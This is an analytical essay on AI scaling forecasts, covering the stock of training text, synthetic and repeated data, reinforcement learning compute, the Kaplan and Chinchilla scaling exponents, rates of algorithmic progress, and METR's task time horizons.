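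| | 2022 estimate, high-quality text | 2024 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Usable stock | about 10 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens (100 trillion to 1 quadrillion) |
| Median date of full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range of dates | mid-2023 to late 2025 (90% interval) | 2026 to 2032 (80% interval) |

The estimate rose 30-fold because of new evidence about how models can be trained, not because people had written 30 times more text. Evidence that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful than books and papers, can train models better raised it fivefold. Experiments in which models learned from the same text several times raised it another two- to fivefold. Training sets were growing about 2.4x a year, so 30 times as much text would last about four years longer, which accounts for the whole difference between the two dates.

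In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues listed better filtering among the developments that could prove them wrong. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, the training set for the Chinese model Qwen 3 had 36 trillion tokens, more than three times their 2022 estimate of all high-quality text, though such totals can include machine-written text. The amount of human writing is a physical limit, but how much training it can support depends on technique.

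The date also depends on how developers divide compute between text and model size. At six operations per parameter per token, a run of C operations with r tokens for each parameter uses

D = √(r × C / 6)

tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI gives 5 × 10²⁸, which corresponds to about 400 trillion tokens, and expected training runs to reach that size in 2028. Many developers use more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. If they overtrained their models fivefold in this way, they would use up the stock by 2027, and if they did so a hundredfold, by 2025.

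Because the text needed grows only with the square root of compute, doubling the stock of text allows four times as much compute, or about one more year of growth. Private messages and closed social networks might bring the raw stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would delay the limit by only a year and a half. They also doubted that any developer could use it all, since rival companies hold the data and their users never agreed to its use in training.

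### Sparse models need more text

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. A small network called a router sends each token to a few expert subnetworks, so only a fraction of the parameters are active for that token. This saves compute, but *Slowdown After 2028* argues that it uses up text faster. In the measurements it cites, a model with one in eight parameters active needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary "dense" model, and a model with one in 32 active needs about six times as many. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, so the post takes six times that, 240, as a plausible ratio for very sparse models.

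At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10²⁸ would need 1.4 quadrillion. A stock of 300 trillion would be enough for only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the largest run in late 2026 is about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and compute grows 4.5x a year, developers would reach the limit in mid-2027 instead of early 2029.

This argument shows how sensitive the date is, but the date itself is less reliable because the ratio of 240 combines results from two separate studies. A developer short of text can also choose a ratio below the best one and accept a somewhat worse model for its compute.

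### Using the same text again

The assumption about repeated passes came from experiments on dense models by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). According to the summary in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as new text, but further passes soon lost their value.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, repeated the test with mixtures of experts. They kept the total number of training tokens the same and reduced the amount of unique text. Dense models with 80 million parameters could train on the same text eight times with little harm. Sparse models with the same number of active parameters began to get worse at four passes and had fallen behind the dense models by 32 passes. The router settles early in training which experts handle which tokens, so each expert keeps training on the same small part of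 the text. The researchers think this leads the expert to memorise that part. Sparse models therefore seem to need more text and to be harmed more by repetition.

They partly remedied this by randomly masking parts of the model during training, which makes memorising harder. With enough masking, the sparse models stayed ahead of the dense ones even beyond 64 passes, but no method they tried fully matched new text. Another kind of sparsity also seems to help. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that training models with half of their connections switched off raised the constant that describes how slowly repeated text loses its value from 4.4 to 6.9.

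In one of Jha and colleagues' tests, unfiltered web text used once produced better models than strictly filtered text used 32 times. A developer that runs short of good text can relax its filter, so the usable stock grows somewhat with demand.

Kim and colleagues studied how well a developer could train models on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens, and with standard methods, extra passes over the text and extra parameters both eventually made the models worse. Penalizing large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual helped, as did training several models independently and averaging their predictions. The researchers extrapolated these gains to infinitely many models of infinite size and estimated that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match them. Most of the benefit doesn't require a huge system, since a single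 model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's improvement.

Their standard method already included repeated passes, so this gain would add to the repetition counted in the 300 trillion tokens. Five times as much text allows about 25 times as much compute, enough for a little over two years of growth at 4.5x a year. But 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the estimated stock, and the researchers rely on fitted scaling laws to predict that the gain persists with more text.

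### Machine-written text

Language models can also write new text to train on. If each generation of models learned only from the previous generation's output, rare facts and styles would gradually disappear. Many recent methods therefore have a model rewrite human documents instead of inventing new ones.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. A separate rewriting model rephrased each document or turned it into another form, such as questions and answers. Whenever the model being trained stopped improving, the researchers retrained the rewriter to focus on what that model had not learned. This made the text 3.4 to 5.2 times as valuable as simple repetition did. The two larger models did better than models trained on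 an equivalent amount of new human text.

However, the rewriter had already learned from other text. The researchers rewarded it for staying faithful to the source, but it may still have added knowledge from outside the limited supply. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, also used an outside model and found a smaller gain. Rephrasing every document 32 times had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much human text, and further rephrasing looked unlikely to add much. Inserting machine-written explanations that connected the parts of a document raised the figure to 1.80. Their comparison was stricter in one respect, because they had already tuned the standard method to prevent memorising. They also measured how well the models predicted ordinary web text, whereas Yu and Xiong used scores on test questions.

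Rephrased text seems to work best when mixed with original text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Meta trained over 1,000 models. With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone, but rephrased text by itself was no faster. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that more variety in the rephrasing instructions stops helping after about 20 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that developers can get more out of a limited supply of original text, but much weaker evidence that they could do without it.

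### From text to problems

In 2024 OpenAI popularised another way to use compute with o1, a "reasoning model". After pre-training, the usual training on text, the model went through reinforcement learning on difficult problems. Developers favour problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with known solutions or programs that must pass a test. The model attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The supply of suitable problems is also limited, but people and models can write more of them.

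Compute for reinforcement learning grew extremely fast at first. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and apparently used ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in 2025, argued that such jumps could continue only until reinforcement learning compute reached the scale of total training compute, which was growing about 4x a year. After that, the two would have to grow together.

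Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute in the largest training runs and grows tenfold every four months, or 1,000x a year. Total compute grows 4x a year, so reinforcement learning's share grows 250x a year and reaches 100% after log 100 ÷ log 250 years, or about ten months.

| Month | Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
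| 4 | 10 | 159 | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 252 | 40% |
| 10 | 316 | 317 | 100% |
| 22 | 1,270 at most | 1,270 | 100% at most |

At the early rate, reinforcement learning would have reached 316,000 by month 22. In practice, growth would slow before month 10 because pre-training takes some of the compute.

The starting share is uncertain. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its R1 model with reinforcement learning. That was about 20% of the compute used to pre-train R1's base model, but less than 1% of the compute in the largest training runs of the time. The starting share has little effect on the date of convergence, since a share of 0.1% instead of 1% would delay it by only five months. The tenfold jumps were therefore a conditional regularity that was bound to end soon, like the growth of training compute before 2018.

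In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so the two seem to have converged roughly on schedule at that company. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses the chart in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, and in November 2025 he judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Company spending figures for 2026 are too coarse to test this because they combine training with research.

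### What reinforcement learning buys

Ord argues that further gains from reinforcement learning will soon require large amounts of compute. His main evidence is two charts OpenAI published of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times more to answer each question, which lets the model reason for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times more compute at the rate in the chart. A later chart covering o1 and o3 supports this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

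The returns are poor partly because reinforcement learning yields little information. A model that predicts text can learn from every token, but after a long attempt at a problem, a model trained by reinforcement learning may learn only whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as text prediction.

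The low returns to reinforcement learning mattered little while it used a small share of training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, or by 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, a factor of 5.5. Ord estimates that by late 2025 developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training.

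He then compares this with the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. By his estimate, reinforcement learning would need another millionfold increase to produce the same improvement. Starting from Grok 4, that increase would take five years of the world's electricity production. He expects developers to be able to afford one or two more tenfold increases, after which they will mostly have to pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses a model.

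Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly and that the data on returns to reinforcement learning are limited. Both points seem right to me. Ord's slope comes mainly from one company's results on one competition, and his comparison with GPT generations multiplies several rough estimates. His calculation is more convincing as an argument that the early rate of improvement per dollar cannot last than as an estimate of how much progress remains. Better problems or training methods could also change the slope.

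A more systematic study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure the returns to training compute and fitted them with S-shaped curves. Ord likewise thinks the straight lines in OpenAI's charts are the middle of an S-curve. But capped test scores flatten in any case, so we cannot tell from the shape alone whether the method has reached its limit.

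Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a study in which models made many attempts at each problem. The trained versions did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them after 8 to 400 attempts, depending on the test. Reinforcement learning might therefore mostly make models more reliable at what they could already do, in which case the supply of text would still limit them indirectly. But the study covered only 150 to 450 training steps, and the post notes that much longer training might create new abilities, as it did for the board-game program AlphaZero.

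### If the text does run out

Once developers have used all the text, they can still train larger models on it. In a simple calculation by Epoch AI with 300 trillion tokens, this can improve models as much as a 100-fold increase in compute would with unlimited text, before the gains level off. Pre-training would then stall unless researchers found ways for models to learn more from each token.

Ord thinks pre-training had already stalled by 2025. In his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he points out that OpenAI increased pre-training compute a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then only another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired. OpenAI's turn to reinforcement learning could explain this slowdown without any shortage of text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that using more compute for initial training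 still improves models, although a growing part of the improvement comes from later techniques.

Capability kept rising as developers changed methods. Broad measures of capability began to rise faster in 2024, and leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025. Bengio and colleagues still consider it plausible that a shortage of data or energy could slow progress or cause a plateau by 2030.

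If a shortage of text caused a plateau, skills whose answers computers cannot easily check, such as writing or legal judgement, should level off first. Mathematics and programming should keep improving for longer, because reinforcement learning can replace text most easily there. If all these skills levelled off together, a shortage of compute or money would be a more likely cause.

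## Scaling-law exponents and the rate of algorithmic progress

The Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter replaced a very different earlier rule. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best number of parameters grows roughly as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, found an exponent of about 0.5. Later experiments showed that the first exponent resulted largely from how Kaplan's team measured it. Researchers have since begun to analyze a second regularity, the apparently steady yearly improvement in training algorithms.

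### What the two exponents prescribe

Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 for parameters implies one of 0.27 for tokens. Suppose a developer has trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens and now gets 100 times as much compute.

| | Kaplan | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29x, to 29 billion | 10x, to 10 billion |
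| Training tokens | 3.5x, to 69 billion | 10x, to 200 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 2.4 | 20 |

Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Chinchilla then did better than larger models trained with a similar amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the extra compute Kaplan's rule requires, assuming Chinchilla's fitted equation is correct. Between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, where testing the rule would have taken the least compute, following it wastes almost nothing. It takes 3.7 times as much compute as necessary at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and about 11 times as much at GPT-3's budget of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

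### How a good fit gave the wrong exponent

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated Kaplan's experiment and corrected the method one step at a time. They used models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88 because the better-known 0.73 already includes an adjustment for batch size. The table shows their results on one of two datasets.

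| Method | Exponent | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's original method | 0.835 | |
| Count the last layer's operations | 0.706 | 38% |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 31% |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 9% |
| Tune the batch size and optimiser, without decay | 0.497 | 22% |

The last layer of a language model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out when counting operations, which understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Because the error varies with model size, it changes the slope of the fitted line as well as its height.

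During warm-up, the first stage of training, the developer gradually raises the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the model. Kaplan's team warmed up every model for about 1.6 billion tokens. Some small models should have finished training by then, so they used extra text just to complete the warm-up. As a result, the best amount of text seemed to grow only slowly with compute. Kaplan's team also used the same batch size for every model, which left the small ones with only a few hundred training steps.

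Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the gap came from the learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction that follows the warm-up. Correcting the decay closed little of the gap. Each correction's share would probably change if the corrections came in a different order, but decay can't be essential, because the final experiment reached an exponent of 0.497 without it.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They started from Chinchilla's fitted equation and left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, because Kaplan's team had not counted them. Simulating models of the sizes Kaplan had used gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. When they trained a few tiny models, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. One cause seems sufficient here, whereas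 Porian and colleagues needed three, partly because Pearce and Song were trying to reproduce the adjusted exponent of 0.73 rather than the original 0.88.

In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of the original method, the straight line explained 99.9% of the variation, and the 95% interval for the exponent was 0.82 to 0.85. Researchers could not have told from the fit or the interval that the high exponent was a measurement artefact. It disappears when they count every operation and tune the small models properly. They would also have discovered it by training larger models, because the last layer then takes a negligible share of the compute and a fixed warm-up takes a small share of the run.

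The newer exponent also varies with the fit, the dataset and the kind of network. Chinchilla's equation implies 0.46, and a later refit of the same data implies 0.51. The developer DeepSeek found 0.58 on one dataset, and another group found 0.35 for a simpler kind of network.

### The power law that survived

Both teams found that a model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as a power law. A loss of 1.9 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 15%. Chinchilla's equation is

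L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from having too small a model, the third is the error from having too little text, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The best N grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), which is 0.5 when the two errors shrink at the same rate.

Porian and colleagues tested this form outside the fitted range by training a model with about three times the compute of their largest earlier experiments. Its loss matched the prediction. When fitted to the experiments with poorly chosen settings, the same form extrapolated badly. A smooth scaling law therefore depends partly on the work researchers put into tuning each model.

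The exact equation is less certain than the general shape. If every model in an experiment has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the data cannot show how much each contributes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted equations to runs like these and used them to predict runs with other ratios. Chinchilla's equation had an average R² of 0.78 and Kaplan's 0.50. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different equation. When it was fitted to an L-shaped part of one grid of model and data sizes, its errors on the most distant models were about a sixth of Chinchilla's. When both equations were fitted to the whole grid, they did about equally well.

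### Why loss might follow a power law

One theory, from *The quantization model of neural scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023), derives the power law from the frequency of skills. It assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills and that models learn the most common ones first. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(1+a), then the combined frequency of all the skills after the n-th is roughly proportional to n^−a. The loss from skills a model has not learned is then a power law in the number it has learned.

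Besides the shape of the curve, this theory predicts that individual skills appear fairly suddenly and that the exponent matches the distribution of skills in the text. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the theory on toy problems, but their evidence for language models is tentative.

Bahri and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural scaling laws*, instead derive the exponent from the geometry of the data. When examples vary in more independent directions, a model needs more parameters to reduce its error by a given fraction. In both theories the exponent depends mainly on the data, so different models trained on the same text should have similar exponents.

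The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Using the same text and tokeniser for both, Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Loss above the floor fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.089 for one with older components. These are close, as the theories would suggest, but the exponent for the LSTM was only 0.067. A defender of the theories could reply that the data determine the best possible exponent and that the LSTM falls short of it, but that would mean the data alone do not determine how a particular model improves.

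Other theorists have derived the Chinchilla exponent of 0.5 in simplified settings. Paquette and colleagues obtained it for a type of linear regression and conjectured that it holds much more widely. Jeon and Van Roy obtained it for data generated by a two-layer network. Both results came after the Chinchilla paper, so they explain the exponent but did not predict it. The exponent of 0.35 for simpler networks suggests that 0.5 does not hold for all networks.

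### The floor under the loss

E, the irreducible loss, looks like a physical ceiling on how well any model can predict text, because even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which word a writer will choose. Pearce and Song give the example of the first token in a document, where the best possible prediction is based on how often each token comes first. Kaplan's equation for loss and compute had no such floor, so it implied that loss would fall toward zero as compute grew.

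The loss floor, E, has to be extrapolated because every model in the experiments had a loss above it. A lower floor with a shallower curve can fit the data almost as well as a higher floor with a steeper one. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, and researchers who refitted their data got 1.82. Under the first fit, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the size of the largest runs in late 2026, would reach a loss of about 1.77, which is below the floor in the second fit.

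E also depends on the text being predicted. Porian and colleagues found values from 1.68 to 2.01 on two web datasets, and Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 for a third dataset. A developer who switched to more predictable text would lower E without making any model more intelligent.

We could not predict when capability will stop improving even with a precise value for the floor on text-prediction loss. Much of the remaining loss could come from unpredictable word choices, while the small part that can still fall may include errors in difficult reasoning. Reinforcement learning also trains models to solve problems, and the floor does not limit how well they can do that.

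### Three rates of algorithmic progress

Forecasters often treat algorithmic progress as a steady yearly multiplier. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. It replaced the parameter count N and dataset size D in Chinchilla's equation with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year, then fitted the equation to hundreds of published models. Because the equation assumes steady growth, a good fit is weak evidence that progress was steady.

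*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability instead of loss, combining results from 38 benchmarks into one score per model. Across three families of Llama models, whose members share a training recipe, the score rose by an average of 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At fixed compute, frontier models gained 0.297 points a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

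The range around that estimate is 1x to 50x, mostly because the estimate varies between model families. Llama 2 alone implies 4x and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20x. The more slowly scores rise with compute, the more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms, so an error in the compute slope causes an error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest figures. Its median trend is 16x a year, and its average with subjective weights is 60x. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and tracks the least compute any developer had used to reach each level of capability.

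This "catch-up" progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because a developer who is catching up can train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A developer can't use distillation to reach a level that no model has reached before.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three rates of 3x to 4x a year but argues that they have little to do with one another, since two concern training efficiency and the third concerns the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, collected more estimates and found rates from 1.1x to 300x. Ho's own guess was 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

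Ho also accepts a serious criticism of the 2024 estimate, which he helped produce. Its equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. If developers with more compute also had better algorithms, the fit could fail to separate the effects of the two, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the improvements behind a 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern Transformer and, one at a time, swapped in older versions of the activation function, the encoding of word order, the normalisation of internal values, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than half.

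The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gave a prediction that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with published estimates for other improvements included, total progress at small scales was less than 100-fold.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see how the gains changed with compute. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute proportional to

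C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39

Its disadvantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute assumed for a notable 2023 model, gave a total gain of about 3,360x. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 352x, moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might have been only 20x, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

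The measured rate therefore also depends on the older model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same algorithm and increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x. A researcher who compared them with LSTMs would report exponential algorithmic progress even though the algorithm had not changed.

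### What would slow if compute did

The 63% figure assumes that compute grows 4.1x a year. If compute grew 2x a year, the same comparison would show growth of about 27%, and none if compute stopped growing. This part of algorithmic progress is a conditional regularity because it would slow if compute growth slowed, even if researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate. The model linking compute to the time horizon relies on a separate mechanism, in which less compute means fewer experiments and therefore fewer discoveries.

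Forecasters who multiply compute by a yearly gain from algorithms to get "effective compute" miss this dependence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual equation misspecified and considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only when developers have enough compute to use them. Under that alternative, even a sudden leap in algorithms from automated research would have limited effects until developers built more computing capacity. Waiting for better algorithms would also bring smaller gains at a fixed scale, so longer training runs would be worthwhile.

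The experiments were small, so how much of the trend depends on compute remains uncertain. The fits start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the headline result applies them at about a million times that scale. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives total gains ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper estimated the gain at 6,930-fold. In all of these variations, most of the gain still depends on scale.

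Kaplan's exponent also came from small models and fitted the data very well, so its history is a reason for caution here. Gundlach and colleagues avoided two of the old mistakes by counting all the operations and making the warm-up a fixed share of each run. They tuned the learning rate at different sizes but list the same batch size for all their LSTMs. Researchers have spent much less time learning to scale LSTMs than Transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

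The experiments also leave out improvements in data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that recent models have trained on large amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 trained mostly on web pages. Llama 2 may well know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared newer training recipes with newer datasets for 2019 to 2025. On what they call a naive reading, better data accounted for most of the progress up to 2024.

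If better data drive much of the trend, slower growth in compute would do less to slow it. Two observations support a large role for data. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. The fast catch-up rates are also hard to explain by scale-dependent algorithms, which lose some of their advantage at lower compute, whereas better data, distillation and training aimed at benchmarks could all help small models.

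Slower growth in compute should therefore affect frontier models more than small ones. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth does.

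## The length of tasks AI can complete, and what drives it

Forecasters often use METR's time horizon to estimate when AI will be able to carry out long projects. Compute, training data and research staff have all grown since 2019, and any of the three could have determined how fast the horizon grew. The usual worry about these forecasts, however, is that growth in compute will slow.

### From human times to a horizon

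METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled professionals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One task, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes about an hour. Another, making a trading simulator run 30 times faster on a graphics processor, takes eight hours. The professionals made over 800 attempts, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. For 21 tasks it used researchers' estimates instead.

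AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and k describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The tasks that agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. If the factor is five, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

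Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. According to the fit, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubles every 204 days.

The slope is more reliable than the individual horizons, because a test suite that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon and shifts the whole line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The slope could still be too shallow if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger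 people, a bias that has not been tested. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart suggests.

Increasing the horizon by a given factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models may therefore have moved through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly without improving unusually fast. This doesn't explain growth beyond half an hour, where difficulty rises almost steadily again.

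### Later doubling times and the 16-hour limit

More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the larger task suite METR introduced in January 2026, gives growth of about 10x a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

The longest horizons are now too long for METR's tasks to measure well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the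 model fails. The original suite had few tasks long enough for this, and its longest took about 30 hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update to METR's tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

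### How compute could set the slope

Whitfill and colleagues derive the link between compute and the horizon from two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε%. Then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where "growth" means the yearly increase in the natural logarithm.

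The second equation describes research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers use for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up research more, and a larger β means that improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms lag behind, this ratio rises and progress speeds up. If they run ahead, it falls and progress slows. The growth rate settles once the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which gives

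growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

At recent growth rates the adjustment takes months. If developers also divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate g, and

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Because the horizon and compute had both grown steadily, Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε was constant. If it stays constant, growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

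They estimate ε at 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. The horizon then grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.885. If compute grows 4x a year, the horizon grows 3.4x a year and doubles every 206 days, almost exactly METR's figure. The match must be partly luck, because both inputs are uncertain. If compute growth slows to 2x a year, the doubling time rises to 413 days. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a month of work (167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings, or 1.9 years at the faster rate of compute growth and 3.8 years at the slower one.

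With OpenAI's projected slowdown from about 2028, AI reaches a one-month task horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it gets there seven years later than the old trend implies, because more of the wait falls in the period of slow growth.

The recent pace is hard to reconcile with the model. On the same figures, for horizons to grow 10x a year, compute would have to grow about 13x a year, roughly three times as fast as it has. The rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might explain the difference. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that training uses a sizeable share of compute.

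### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, models that share their algorithms should lie on a straight line in a plot of log horizon against log training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

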